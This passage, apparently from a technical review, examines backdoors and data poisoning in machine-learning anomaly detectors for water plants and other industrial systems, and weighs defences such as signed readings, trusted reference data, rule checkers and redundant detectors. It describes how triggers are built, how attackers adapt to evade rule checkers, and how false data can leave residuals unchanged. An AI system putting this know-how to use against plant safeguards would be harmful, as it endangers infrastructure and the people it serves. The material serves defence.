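The centrifuges at Natanz show two other ways an attack could cause physical damage. When the protection system isolates several centrifuges in the same group, gas pressure rises in the rest, so a burst of false alarms could overload healthy machines if the exhaust valves did not compensate. A rotor also vibrates strongly when it passes through certain critical speeds as it accelerates or slows down, and it can break each time. An attacker who caused repeated false shutdowns could therefore wear out the centrifuges without making them spin too fast.

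In water and oil pipelines, the danger is a pressure surge. When a valve stops a moving column of liquid very quickly, the pressure rises by approximately

Δ*p* = *ρ* × *a* × Δ*v*

where *ρ* is the liquid's density, *a* is the speed of a pressure wave in the pipe and Δ*v* is the change in flow speed. For water at 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre, a wave speed of 1,000 metres per second and a flow of 1 metre per second, the rise is a million pascals, or 10 bar. That could burst a weak pipe. The full surge occurs only if the valve closes before the wave returns from the far end, which takes two seconds in a one-kilometre pipe. A valve that closes over several minutes avoids most of it.

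Even an uncompromised detector could cause accidents if engineers connected it directly to a shutdown. With the 88 false alarms a year from the earlier example, it would stop the plant about every four days. If one shutdown in 1,000 led to an accident, the plant would have an accident about every 11 years, compared with one every 1,000 years without an alarm. A backdoor would let an attacker choose when to shut the plant down, for instance during a large fire, when the shutdown would leave a town without water.

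### How fast harm follows

The consequences of a silent detector depend heavily on how long a fault takes to become harmful.

| Setting | Time available | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Crack in a laser weld | About a quarter of a second | Images showing the crack in the experiment of Huo and colleagues |
| Short circuit on a power line | Usually less than a second | Speed of automatic protection |
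| Centrifuge with the wrong rotor speed | 15 to 50 minutes for one attack | Langner |
| Small water tank | One hour | The worked example |
| Large petrol tank | About two and a half hours to overflow, then 24 minutes to the explosion | COMAH Competent Authority |
| Ruptured oil pipeline | The spill begins at once and can grow for hours | The Marshall rupture |
| Misleading solar or wind forecast | Up to a day | The day-ahead schedules of Chen and colleagues |
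| Growing crack in a bridge | Often months or years | General engineering experience |

These times come from single cases and examples, and they vary widely within each sector. A toxic gas leak at a chemical plant can hurt people within minutes, while a slow temperature change may only spoil a batch.

When a short circuit occurs, automatic relays disconnect the line before an operator can read an alarm. A backdoored fault classifier therefore mostly affects the repair afterwards, by delaying it or sending the crew to the wrong place. When voltage stays slightly too high for hours, operators have more time to act on an alarm, so hiding that kind of fault may be more useful to an attacker.

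For slow faults, such as a growing crack, a suppression backdoor must keep working through months of readings, and an inspector may find the fault in the meantime. The backdoor should be most useful to an attacker for faults that develop over minutes or hours, when operators could still prevent the damage but may have no other reason to look. Faults in water tanks, fuel depots and many chemical processes develop on this timescale.

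In very fast processes, no person can respond in time, so engineers have the strongest reason to connect a detector directly to a valve or switch. A false alarm triggered by a backdoor would then operate that equipment before anyone could stop it.

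## Checking the training data and the model

Keeping a backdoor out of a detector is easier than finding one afterwards, so the checks should start with the training data. Each stage of building and using a detector has its own check.

| Stage | Check | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Sign each reading close to the PLC | A falsified sensor still produces validly signed readings |
| Choosing training data | Compare it with a trusted reference period kept offline | The reference period may lack rare operating states |
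| Before release | Run the new model and earlier ones on the same data | The trigger may be missing from that data |
| Retraining | Hold new data back and release the new model in steps | Slow poisoning can pass every step |
| After a suspected attack | Return to an older model | The older model may be outdated or already poisoned |

### Signed and traceable readings

A digital signature is a code that a device computes from a message with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that the message came from that device and that nobody has changed it since. If the PLC, or a small gateway beside it, signs each reading together with the sensor's name, the time and a running number, engineers can tell whether someone altered, inserted or deleted rows in the historian.

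Signatures should make it harder both to plant the BATADAL backdoor and to trigger it. The planted rows contained pump states that never occurred, so an intruder could not give them valid signatures. To present the trigger, the attacker changed pump states on their way from SCADA to the detector, and a detector that verifies signatures would reject the changed values. An attacker who controls the PLC or holds its key could still plant and trigger the backdoor.

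A signature can confirm where a reading came from, but not that it is true. In the poisoning experiments of Kravchik and colleagues, the attacker controls the sensor, so the PLC would sign the false value. They also doubt that a second sensor would help. Redundancy protects against faults, but related sensors usually share a location, a level of protection and a supplier, so a determined attacker may reach all of them.

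Engineers also need to know which readings were used to train each model. For each model, they can record the training rows, the weeks someone excluded and why, the program version, the settings and the threshold. If they later discover that someone falsified readings in March, they can list every model trained on those readings.

### A trusted reference period

A trusted reference period is a stretch of records that staff have checked against other evidence, such as gauge readings, laboratory samples and maintenance logs. The plant keeps a copy offline, where an intruder in the historian cannot change it. The period should cover all seasons and the usual pump configurations, because otherwise engineers may mistake a legitimate operating state for tampering.

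Even a simple comparison with this period could expose some triggers. Only 88 of the 4,096 possible pump and valve combinations occurred in the normal BATADAL data. If a thousand rows of a new training set contained a combination not among those 88, a short program would find it.

The trigger in the SWaT experiment by Kim and colleagues would pass that check because it consisted of two flow readings. Those flows normally rise and fall together, but the researchers reversed that relation in 22 percent of the samples. Engineers could look for such changes by comparing how strongly each pair of sensors moves together in the reference period and in the new data. With 44 readings, there are only 946 pairs to compare. This check could also miss a more careful attacker, who would alter fewer rows.

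### Comparing models before release

Before releasing a retrained detector, engineers can run it and the previous version on the reference period and on recorded or simulated attacks. They should compare the residuals for each sensor as well as the overall scores.

This comparison can miss a well-made backdoor. In the tank example, the clean and backdoored networks differ only when the trigger is present.

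The plant can therefore keep an older, trusted detector running beside the new one. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes this idea for classifiers, where the defender trains a second model on trusted data, gives both models every live input, and treats the input as poisoned if their outputs differ. With the trigger present, the two reconstructions of the overfilled tank (0.55 and 0.84) would differ by 0.29, and the older detector would raise its own alarm.

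Running an older and a newer detector together produces more false alarms than running one. If each flags 1 percent of normal samples independently, together they flag about 2 percent. The older detector will also get worse as the plant changes.

Comparing each model only with its immediate predecessor can miss slow poisoning. In Kravchik and colleagues' simulated chemical plant, the attacker needed between four and 11 doses. If each of 11 retraining rounds moved a reconstruction by 0.03, every individual change would be well below the threshold of 0.10, but the total would be 0.33. Engineers should also compare every new model with the oldest one they still trust.

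### Staged retraining and rollback

In staged retraining, engineers check new data before training a candidate model on it. They run the candidate for a few weeks without connecting it to the alarms, then use it in one part of the plant before the rest.

Retraining on an unpredictable schedule also helps. In experiments by Kravchik and colleagues, the attacker knows when to inject poison so that it enters the next training set. Without that knowledge, they write, the attacker would have to inject it several times. Each extra attempt disturbs the process again and gives staff another chance to notice.

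When engineers roll back to an earlier version of the model, they also have to restore its old threshold, because a threshold set on poisoned data may be too high. Going back one version is enough only if that version was trained before the poisoning started, so the plant needs to keep several versions. An old model may raise many false alarms about seasonal changes or new equipment until engineers retrain it on checked data.

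### When retraining should stop

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, proved that under certain conditions poisoning through retraining can move a detector only a limited distance, however long the attacker continues. Their detector is much simpler than an autoencoder. It calculates the average *c* of its training points and flags a new point *x* if

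‖*x* − *c*‖ > *r*

where *r* is a fixed radius. In the version they analysed most closely, each accepted point moves the average slightly:

*c*(new) = *c* + (*x* − *c*)/*n*

Here *n* sets how slowly the detector learns. The attacker's best strategy is to send points at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the planned attack. Each point moves the centre by *r*/*n*.

An attacker who supplies all the new data can move the detector's centre as far as they want. Any normal data that also arrives pulls the centre back, but once the centre has moved far enough, the detector starts rejecting normal points on the far side, and those points no longer affect the centre. These rejections are false alarms, so a limit on false alarms prevents the centre from moving indefinitely.

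Suppose the attacker supplies a share *ν* of the new points. If the false alarm rate exceeds *α*, the system returns to a safe earlier state and temporarily stops learning. Kloft and Laskov showed that the expected displacement *D*, measured in radii, then satisfies

E(*D*) ≤ (*ν* + *α*(1 − *ν*)) / ((1 − *ν*)(1 − *α*))

With *ν* at 5 percent and *α* at 0.5 percent, the centre moves by at most about 0.058 radii on average. When *α* is close to zero, the bound is roughly *ν*/(1 − *ν*), so an attacker who needs to move the centre by 0.18 radii must supply about 15 percent of the data.

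Tests on web traffic agreed well with the theory. For one attack on a web server, the calculated critical share of attacker traffic was 15.2 percent. In simulations, poisoning succeeded when the attacker supplied 16 percent of the traffic and failed at 14 percent. Across the 20 kinds of attack tested, the critical share ranged from 5.5 to 15.2 percent.

The proof assumes that normal points are independent, come from a fixed distribution, and lie symmetrically around the original centre, within its radius. It also assumes that the attacker can add points but cannot alter anyone else's.

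Several of these assumptions fail in an industrial plant. The plant's normal behaviour drifts, which is why the detector is retrained. An attacker who controls a sensor also falsifies part of every row recorded during the attack, so for that period *ν* is 100 percent, the denominator is zero, and the bound gives no protection. If the attacker falsifies one hour in ten, *ν* is 10 percent and this simple detector would move by at most about 0.12 radii. Nobody has proved a similar limit for an autoencoder.

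The stopping rule also catches only poisoning that causes false alarms. Kravchik and colleagues designed their poison so that normal data stayed below the threshold, and a suppression backdoor has little effect on normal data either. The rule is still useful because it stops careless poisoning and keeps the detector from learning from faulty sensors.

Kloft and Laskov suggest collecting new data for a period, such as 24 hours, to estimate the false alarm rate before the detector learns from it. A small waterworks would need a longer period than a busy website to get a reliable estimate. At one reading a minute, a rate of 0.5 percent produces about seven false alarms a day, and chance alone can easily change that to four or ten. An attacker who can cause false alarms might also use this check to block retraining until the detector is out of date.

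### Checks designed for classifiers

Most methods for finding a backdoor in a trained model assume that the model sorts inputs into classes. An autoencoder trained only on normal data has no classes, so engineers would have to adapt these methods.

| Check | How it works in a classifier | Difficulty with an autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | Divides the training samples of each class into two groups by the network's internal activity, then looks for a poisoned group | All samples belong to one class, and the groups may just reflect pumps being on or off |
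| Pruning | Removes neurons that are inactive on clean data, then retrains the rest | The narrow middle layers have few neurons to spare |
| Trigger reconstruction | Searches for a small change that moves many inputs into the same class | There is no target class to search for |
| Run-time input inspection | Copies the most influential part of an input onto a known example and checks whether the label changes | There is no label |

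Walita and colleagues discuss activation clustering, pruning and run-time inspection as defences against their own backdoor, but they did not test any of them. They expect pruning to damage the autoencoder's reconstructions. They consider activation clustering suitable, which seems optimistic because the method always splits the data into two groups, and data from an industrial process can form two groups for many reasons other than poisoning. The method also requires the poisoned training data, which a supplier may not hand over.

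Trigger reconstruction might work better than the table suggests. Engineers could search for a pattern that lowers the residual of known anomalies instead of one that changes the class. For a trigger made of 12 pump and valve states, they could try all 4,096 combinations. Pairing each combination with each of the 3,596 attack samples in BATADAL gives about 14.7 million inputs, which is manageable for such a small network.

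Clean detectors have blind spots too, so engineers would need to repeat the search on a detector trained only on the reference period. A combination would be worth investigating if it made the new detector miss many anomalies that the trusted one still caught. Apparently no one has tried this. The search would be much harder for triggers made of sensor values, because there are far too many possible values to test.

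For a similar check at run time, the plant could copy the pump states from a live row onto a stored anomaly and see whether the residual fell below the threshold. Walita and colleagues think an existing method for images could find their trigger, but warn that it would complicate the system and might add errors.

No published study seems to have tested any of these checks on a backdoored industrial detector trained only on normal data. *Backdoor Attack against One-Class Sequential Anomaly Detection Models* (2024) demonstrated a backdoor that hides anomalies from detectors trained on normal sequences, but left defence to future work.

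### What happened when researchers tested them on forecasts

The closest tests used forecasting models, which also output numbers instead of classes. *TimeGuard* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 13 defences from classification to forecasting and tested them on traffic, weather and electricity transformer data. Activation clustering was not among them, but three of the methods also filter suspicious training samples.

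The table shows some of their results for traffic data against the *BACKTIME* attack. The third column gives the average gap between the forecast with the trigger and the false forecast the attacker wanted, so a larger gap is better for the defender. The last column gives the ordinary forecast error without the trigger.

| Defence | Needs trusted data | Gap from attacker's forecast | Error without trigger |
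|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 14.2 | 17.6 |
| Sample filtering (Spectral) | No | 15.2 | 18.7 |
| Trigger reconstruction (IMS) | – | 14.4 | 18.4 |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | 18.2 | 18.9 |
| Pruning and fine-tuning | Yes | 19.7 | 18.7 |
| PDB (a defence used during training) | Yes | 22.4 | 19.0 |
| TimeGuard | No | 39.3 | 18.0 |

Filtering and trigger reconstruction had almost no effect. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the attacker altered only 30 percent of the channels (the separate data series), so any measure of a whole sample mostly reflects unaltered data. A search for a trigger across all channels also includes too many that the attacker left unaltered. The same problem could arise in a water network, where a trigger may occupy 12 of 43 readings.

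Methods that look for samples the model learns unusually fast also failed. After a few passes through the data, the model's errors on poisoned and clean samples were about the same.

TimeGuard is a defence that judges each channel separately. Planted samples tend to resemble each other closely, so it begins training with more varied ones. It then gradually adds other samples, up to half of the data by default. TimeGuard increased average training time by more than half but did not slow down the finished model.

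Ordinary repairs such as fine-tuning work better with trusted data. Obioma and colleagues measured how often a triggered forecast came closer to the attacker's target than to the truth. Against *BACKTIME*, fine-tuning on the suspect data reduced this rate only from 79.5 to 78.3 percent, while fine-tuning on a clean part of it reduced the rate to 55.2 percent. This is a good reason to keep a reference period, although the repaired model's triggered forecasts were still closer to the attacker's target more than half the time.

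Run-time inspection did poorly in tests by Nguyen and colleagues. The best of three methods had an average AUC of 0.551, little better than guessing. With the slowest method, processing 200 traffic samples took 278 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds without inspection. The researchers consider such delays impractical for real-time use. But a waterworks that takes one reading a minute could tolerate 1.4 seconds per sample, so poor accuracy is the larger obstacle.

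A plant might instead screen the inputs with an ordinary anomaly detector. In *BadTime*, Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested two such detectors, both trained on clean data, on inputs containing the attack's trigger. Across six datasets, average AUCs ranged from 0.44 to 0.58 for one detector and from 0.50 to 0.63 for the other. With thresholds that flagged 5 percent of clean inputs, the detectors flagged at most 8 percent of triggered inputs on average.

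The detectors did work on cruder changes, with AUCs between 0.63 and 1.00 when the researchers shifted the same readings by three standard deviations. They missed the trigger because the researchers built it from pieces of real data and penalised sudden jumps and values outside the usual range.

### Looking for repeated false targets

Obioma and colleagues propose SafeTime, a defence that looks for what the attacker wants the model to predict after the trigger, rather than for the trigger itself. A forecasting model learns only the average of the attacker's changes to the values after the trigger, so those changes must have something in common. SafeTime therefore searches for recurring unusual patterns.

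Many innocent patterns also come back, such as the morning rush in traffic data. SafeTime handles these by comparing each suspicious moment with the same time of day on other days. It proceeds in these steps:

1. It finds movements that are unusual for their time of day.
2. It tests whether their shape recurs within a channel, or across several channels at once, more than at the same time on other days.
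3. It checks whether the pattern remains after accounting for what the other channels predict.
4. It replaces the training targets of each suspicious channel with estimates from the channels it considers clean.
5. Engineers then train the forecasting model as usual.

The researchers tested SafeTime against four published attacks, using six types of forecasting model and five datasets, three of them on traffic. The table shows the attack's success with the trigger minus its success without the trigger.

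| Attack | Before SafeTime | After SafeTime |
|---|---|---|
| BACKTIME, average | 0.644 | 0.013 |
| TDBA, average | 0.185 | 0.030 |
| DEBA-MTS, range over datasets | 0.600–0.998 | At most 0.030 |
| IFBA, range over datasets | 0.577–0.961 | At most 0.051 |

The figures for DEBA-MTS and IFBA come from one type of forecasting model. On another type, IFBA kept an effect of 0.124, higher than the maximum of 0.096 given in the paper's abstract.

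In the main tests, which used the *BACKTIME* and TDBA attacks, SafeTime found 2,759 of 2,765 attacked channels and wrongly flagged 124 others. On clean data it flagged 16 of 1,177 channels, but eight of these were among the 21 weather channels. False flags can harm forecasts when there are few channels to estimate from. In one weather test with nine false flags, the ordinary forecast error tripled.

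Obioma and colleagues also tested an attacker who had full knowledge of SafeTime and could try each version of the poison against it. Attacks on many channels still failed. But an attacker who targeted only one of the 96 electricity channels, the one SafeTime had missed, kept almost the full effect (0.559 out of 0.565 in one case). This could matter in a plant, where falsifying one important sensor may be enough to cause damage.

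SafeTime was tested only on forecasting models. It might work on an anomaly detector that forecasts the next readings, because a false-alarm backdoor in such a detector also depends on false values after the trigger. The plant would need a regular daily cycle and enough related sensors to estimate the readings of the suspicious ones.

SafeTime is poorly suited to detecting the autoencoder backdoor in the BATADAL study. The planted rows combined the trigger with many different sensor readings, so there is no shared false target to find. The trigger does repeat, and in some tests by Obioma and colleagues, SafeTime flagged every attacked channel from repeated triggers alone. But those triggers were short movements in continuous data. A list of unused pump combinations would be a simpler way to find the BATADAL trigger.

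### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A supplier who controls the training can, in theory, make a backdoor impossible to detect. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, under the standard cryptographic assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

Their first construction uses a digital signature as the trigger. The supplier adds a hidden check that makes the model change its answer only if the input contains a valid signature. Nobody without the supplier's secret key can produce one. A customer could therefore test the model on any feasible number of inputs and almost certainly never find one that activates the backdoor.

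That proof covers customers who can only run the model. Someone who could read its program might notice the signature check. For certain learning methods that begin with randomly chosen features, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that even a customer with the complete model and all its training data cannot detect the backdoor. The supplier can use the agreed data and training method, and manipulate only the random numbers.

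The theorem shows only that some backdoors are undetectable. The backdoors in the water experiments noticeably reduced recall, so ordinary tests could have raised suspicion. The proofs also concern classifiers whose supplier runs the training, so they do not show that an intruder who only alters records in a historian could hide a backdoor equally well.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites a later approach, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2025), which removes backdoors without detecting them. It relies on knowing something about the correct answers. Suppose the correct answer *f*(*x*) is a linear function of the input. Then, for any random *r*,

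*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*)

Because the input *x* may contain a trigger, the customer replaces it with two inputs, *x* + *r* and *r*, where *r* is random, and subtracts the model's second answer from its first. Both inputs look random, so the trigger is very unlikely to survive in either. Repeating this with different values of *r* corrects occasional errors.

This works only when the correct answers have a suitable known structure, which an autoencoder's ideal reconstructions generally lack. Where a simple physical relation links readings such as tank level and flow, operators can check that relation directly, without the model.

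### Accepting a model from a supplier

A plant should still test a supplier's model on trusted data and recorded attacks, because this catches crude backdoors and ordinary mistakes. But passing these tests does not prove that the model has no backdoor, and neither the supplier nor an outside laboratory can use tests alone to certify that it has none.

If possible, the plant should buy the training program and train the detector itself on signed data. Detectors for a few dozen sensors are small, so training them takes little computing power. The plant should also choose the random numbers used in training, after the supplier has fixed the program and settings. If the supplier chooses them, repeating the training exactly could reproduce the same backdoor.

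Engineers then have to trust the training program instead of the finished model, but they can read the program and compare it with other versions. A small utility without staff who can do this could pay an independent firm to train the detector, or run the supplier's model beside a simple one trained on data from the utility's own reference period. Principal component analysis would be a reasonable choice for the simple model, since its results changed little in the tests on contaminated data.

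## Protecting the plant when the detector cannot be trusted

If a backdoor escapes every check of the training data and the model, the plant has to stay safe without the detector. Engineers can test the sensor readings against the laws of physics, run a second detector and rely on separate safety equipment, and staff can inspect the plant in person.

### A mass-balance check

A physical invariant is a relation that must hold if the readings are true. In a tank with vertical sides, the change in level Δ*L* over an interval Δ*t* must equal

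Δ*L* = (*Q*(in) − *Q*(out)) × Δ*t* / *A*

where *Q*(in) and *Q*(out) are the flows into and out of the tank and *A* is its floor area. A rule checker is a program that tests such relations on live data and raises an alarm when the two sides differ by more than a set tolerance.

Suppose a tank with a floor area of 2 square metres receives 2.0 cubic metres an hour and loses 0.8. Its level should rise by 5 centimetres in five minutes. If a falsified sensor reports no change, the reported and expected levels differ by 5 centimetres, well above a tolerance of, say, 1.5 centimetres.

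An attacker who understates the rise by 1.4 centimetres every five minutes would stay within the tolerance and hide about 17 centimetres an hour. Running the same check over an hour could catch this, but small meter errors also add up in that time, so engineers cannot make the hourly tolerance very tight.

A mass balance exposes false readings but misses dangerous conditions that the sensors report correctly. If a valve sticks open and the tank overfills, the level and flow readings still agree. Engineers need rules based on the control logic to catch this. One of the SWaT rules that Jia and colleagues list requires the first tank's inlet valve to be open 12 seconds after the level reaches 500 millimetres or less. A matching rule for high levels would require the valve to be closed. A valve that stuck open would break that rule even if the detector raised no alarm, provided the valve reported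 its true position.

### Which triggers would break a rule

Nobody appears to have tested a rule checker against a backdoored industrial detector, so the table below is inferred from how the triggers work.

| Trigger | Rule that could expose it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Pump and valve states that never occur together (BATADAL) | A list of permitted combinations, or "a running pump must have flow" | Exposed |
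| Two flows that move in opposite directions (SWaT) | A relation between the two flows | Exposed, but a tank balance alone might miss it |
| A rare but legitimate operating state | None | Missed |
| Small changes within the tolerances | None | Missed |
| A real object on a structure | None, because the readings are true | Missed |

A tank balance check might miss the SWaT trigger because Kim and colleagues adjusted a tank level to match the altered flows. *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* makes physical feasibility a general requirement for attacks on such systems, so careful attackers will probably choose triggers that break few rules.

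The rule checker's location also affects what it can detect. In the BATADAL attack of Walita and colleagues, the attacker adds the trigger after the data leaves SCADA. A checker inside the PLC would therefore never receive the trigger, but it might catch the anomaly that the trigger is meant to hide. A checker at the detector's input would receive the trigger. If the plant runs the same rules in both places and only one checker raises an alarm, engineers know that the data changed in between.

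### When the attacker adapts to the rules

In 2021, Jia and colleagues tested a rule checker against evasion attacks on a forecasting detector for SWaT. The checker used 23 rules that earlier researchers had derived from the plant's design. Without the checker, the strongest attack reduced the detector's accuracy from 89 to 29 percent. The rules caught 88 percent of the manipulated inputs and brought accuracy back to 86 percent.

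About 71 percent of the inputs that the checker caught broke the same rule, which requires two pumps to be off after a chemical reading falls below 240. Seven of the rules were never broken, so the number of rules is a poor measure of how much protection they give.

The researchers then let the attacker search for pump and valve states that would pass the checker. The attacker could see whether each attempt passed but did not know the rules. Accuracy fell to 40 percent and the checker raised no alarm. The search worked because most of the rules depend on the states of pumps and valves, and small changes to sensor readings rarely affect them.

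For these attacks, Jia and colleagues assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the detector and controlled data in transit to the PLCs. They did not examine whether an attacker could use the attacks to damage the plant. Still, a plant should not let outsiders query its rule checker, and it should limit how many failed attempts can pass without investigation.

### Detectors that accept impossible readings

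Separate physical rules may still be needed alongside a learned detector, because the detector may not have learned the plant's physics. Erba and Tippenhauer (2020), in *No Need to Know Physics*, tested this on four published detectors that learn from process data. They replaced the readings with values that no running plant would produce, such as a constant equal to each sensor's average.

| What the detector examines | Recall before | Readings held constant | All readings replayed |
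|---|---|---|---|
| The pattern of one sensor over time | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Rules mined from many sensors | 0.47 | 0.0005 | 0.01 |
| Forecasts of one sensor | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.005 |
| Three sensors, each at two moments | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The starting values are not comparable because the rows come from different datasets and the researchers had to rebuild two of the detectors from their descriptions, but the drops are still striking. Three of the four detectors accepted a plant in which nothing moves, even though a person would see at once that something was wrong.

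The fourth detector resisted because it checked both whether the sensors agreed with each other (spatial consistency) and whether each one changed plausibly over time (temporal consistency). When Erba and Tippenhauer removed the comparison over time, constant readings reduced its recall from 0.99 to zero. Without the comparison between sensors, every false signal they tried succeeded.

The mined rules failed in ways that also matter for defending against backdoors. Many of them applied only when something happened, such as a pump starting, so a frozen plant never activated them. Pump states that the detector had never seen broke no rule either, because no rule mentioned them. The BATADAL trigger consists of such states, so a rule like "if pump 1 runs, flow must be high" could miss it. With a list of permitted states, any state not on the list raises an alarm.

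Engineers should draw up that list from the plant's operating instructions as well as its records. Otherwise, the first legitimate use of an emergency pump will cause a false alarm.

### Physics-based detection since then

What the plant measures determines how many attacks physical rules can catch. Nijsse and colleagues used a program to find rules in clean data, then counted a recorded attack as covered if more than 1 percent of its rows broke at least one rule.

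| Testbed | Rules | Attacks covered |
|---|---|---|
| SWaT, strict settings | 5 | 12 of 35 |
| SWaT, looser settings | 9 | 20 of 35 |
| WADI | 7 | 3 of 14 |

The researchers loosened the settings after the five rules missed a ten-hour attack, so the second row may somewhat overstate performance. Results on WADI were poor because its simulated consumers' water use is not metered, and the program found no reliable mass balance there. On a fourth testbed, with a boiler and a steam turbine, the program found only three weak relations.

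Nijsse and colleagues use the rules to screen training data, which is easier than raising live alarms. The nine rules flagged 0.36 percent of normal SWaT rows, which is harmless when screening a large batch. In live use, with a row every five seconds, that rate would produce about 62 false flags a day, so engineers would have to require several consecutive flags before raising an alarm or widen the tolerances.

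The screening also limited attackers who knew its rules. When they adjusted their poisoned data to fit, 38 of 60 batches passed, but the adjustment alone removed about half of the poison's effect on the detector. In one adjusted batch, a flow meter read minus 62 cubic metres an hour, which a simple range check would catch. Poisoned data spliced together from genuine recordings passed because each piece satisfied the rules.

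Writing good rules used to take an engineer a long time for each plant. *PIA* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour, November 2026) gives the job to an AI agent. The agent receives a description of the plant and a year of normal data, proposes relations, tests them on the data and submits between 4 and 24. The finished rule checker runs without the agent. On BATADAL's test attacks, the version that used Claude Opus 5.5 performed much better than detectors trained on the same normal data.

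| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules written by the agent | 0.885 | 0.874 | 0.878 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.904 | 0.349 | 0.504 |
| Autoencoder | 0.880 | 0.329 | 0.478 |

Most of the gain came from attacks that used false readings to hide their effects. In one, the attacker replayed old readings from a pumping station, but these no longer matched the live pressure at the neighboring station. Another attack falsified a tank level on its way to a controller while the reported level stayed in its normal range. The rules flagged only 19 percent of that attack's duration.

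The agent's physical knowledge was not enough by itself, since F1 fell by 0.28 when it had to write rules without testing them on data. It still reached an F1 of 0.858 when it had the data but the sensor names were anonymized, which makes it less likely that it was just recalling published accounts of this well-known benchmark.

Designing a detector took the agent about three minutes, so effort is no longer a good reason for a plant to have no rules. However, Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues tested only one simulated network, and no backdoors or poisoned data. The program fits each rule's constants to the plant's archive, so altered records could distort them. Engineers can check for this by comparing a constant with its expected physical value, which is impossible with a neural network. In a fitted mass balance, for example, the constant that multiplies the flow should equal Δ*t*/*A*,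 which they can calculate from the tank's drawings.

Physical consistency is also no proof of truth if the attacker controls enough readings. Power grids show this clearly. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment*, describe the usual check, in which the readings *z* follow from the state of the grid *x* through a matrix *H*, plus noise. The residual is *r* = *Sz*, where the matrix *S* satisfies *SH* = 0. If an attacker adds *Hc* to the readings, for any false change *c* in the state, then

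*S*(*z* + *Hc*) = *Sz* + *SHc* = *Sz*

The residual does not change, so the check detects nothing unusual. Li and colleagues built a detector for a related attack that makes very small changes, and in simulations it found changes that an autoencoder missed. Even with such a detector, a plant needs readings that the attacker cannot reach, because an attack can leave the residual unchanged.

### A second detector

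Two detectors protect against a backdoor only if it is not in both of them. They can share a flaw in several ways:

- **The same archive.** If both learn from the same altered historian records, both may learn the same trigger.
- **The same live data.** A convincing replay deceives every detector that receives it.
- **The same supplier.** One dishonest employee or one intrusion can affect both products.
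- **The same gaps.** If neither training set contains an emergency operating mode, both may raise a false alarm when it begins.

Using a different kind of model helps less reliably. Erba and colleagues found that their method for hiding attacks from an autoencoder also worked against two other types of neural network, although the poison of Kravchik and colleagues did not transfer between models. A neural network is better paired with a rule checker than with another neural network, because a rule checker depends much less on the archive.

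The best second detector uses data from sensors that the first one does not receive. Erba and Tippenhauer compare this to catching an attacker who replays old street camera footage by noticing that the weather outside is different. In a waterworks, a meter on a pump's electricity supply could show that the pump is running when it is reported as off. The meter would help only if its data did not pass through the compromised computer.

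The plant must also decide how many detectors have to agree. The table assumes that the detectors fail independently and that each has a recall of 0.9 and a false alarm rate of 1 percent per hour.

| Arrangement | False alarms a year | Recall | Recall if a backdoor silences one | Chance that one triggered false alarm gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 88 | 0.90 | 0 | 100% |
| Alarm if either of two flags | 174 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 100% |
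| Alarm only if both flag | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 | 1% |
| Alarm if two of three flag | 2.6 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 2% |

Requiring both detectors to agree before raising an alarm nearly eliminates false alarms, but it lets an attacker who compromises either detector suppress the alarm. Raising an alarm when either detector reports an anomaly protects better against missed anomalies. Checking the 87 or so extra false alarms would take about 22 hours a year at 15 minutes each, and they could also reduce staff trust in the system. For a small plant, accepting an alarm from either detector is probably the better choice as long as the alarms are only advisory.

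Two out of three looks best in the table, but few plants could find three truly independent detectors. False alarms also tend to coincide, for example when a pump starts, so the actual numbers for the last two rows would be higher.

### Keeping the detector away from the controls

A safety instrumented system should take no input from the detector, and the detector should have no permission to change the safety system's settings. No action at the plant should be allowed just because the detector has raised no alarm. If the control program lets operators bypass an interlock whenever the detector reports normal operation, a suppression backdoor can disable the interlock too.

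CISA advises particular caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. In its principles, it recommends keeping a human in the loop and returning the plant to conventional automation if the AI's performance falls below set limits. It also advises that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in industrial plants.

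If a detector must act automatically, engineers can restrict it to actions that do little harm when they are wrong. For example, it could slow an inlet pump by 10 percent, at most once a day, until an operator confirms the alarm. An attacker who triggered ten false alarms a day would then cause only one small change a day. The PLC has to enforce this limit, because an attacker who has altered the detector's software could remove a limit set there.

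CISA also recommends that plants push data out to AI systems rather than give those systems lasting access to the control network. For data sent to a business network, it recommends one-way transfer. The strictest form uses a data diode, whose hardware can carry data in only one direction. An intruder who takes over a detector on the receiving side of a diode cannot use that connection to send commands to the PLCs.

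A data diode does not stop a backdoor from working. The trigger can reach the detector along with the other readings, or an intruder on the detector's side can add it there. The detector's alarms also cannot return through the diode, so operators need a separate screen for them.

### When staff suspect the detector

Engineers who retrain or reinstall a suspicious detector straight away may restore protection, but they can also destroy the evidence of what went wrong. CISA advises plants to include ways to bypass or replace an AI system in their incident plans. For a tank, staff could proceed in this order:

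1. Read the level at the tank and stop filling if it is too high.
2. Disconnect the detector from any automatic action, but keep it running.
3. Rely on fixed alarms and the rule checker, and schedule extra manual readings.
4. Copy the model, its threshold, its training data and the access logs to offline storage.
5. Compare the readings the detector received with those in the PLC and the historian.
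6. Replay the stored readings through the suspect model and an older one on an isolated computer.
7. Return to a checked model only after finding the cause, or after replacing everything that could have caused it.

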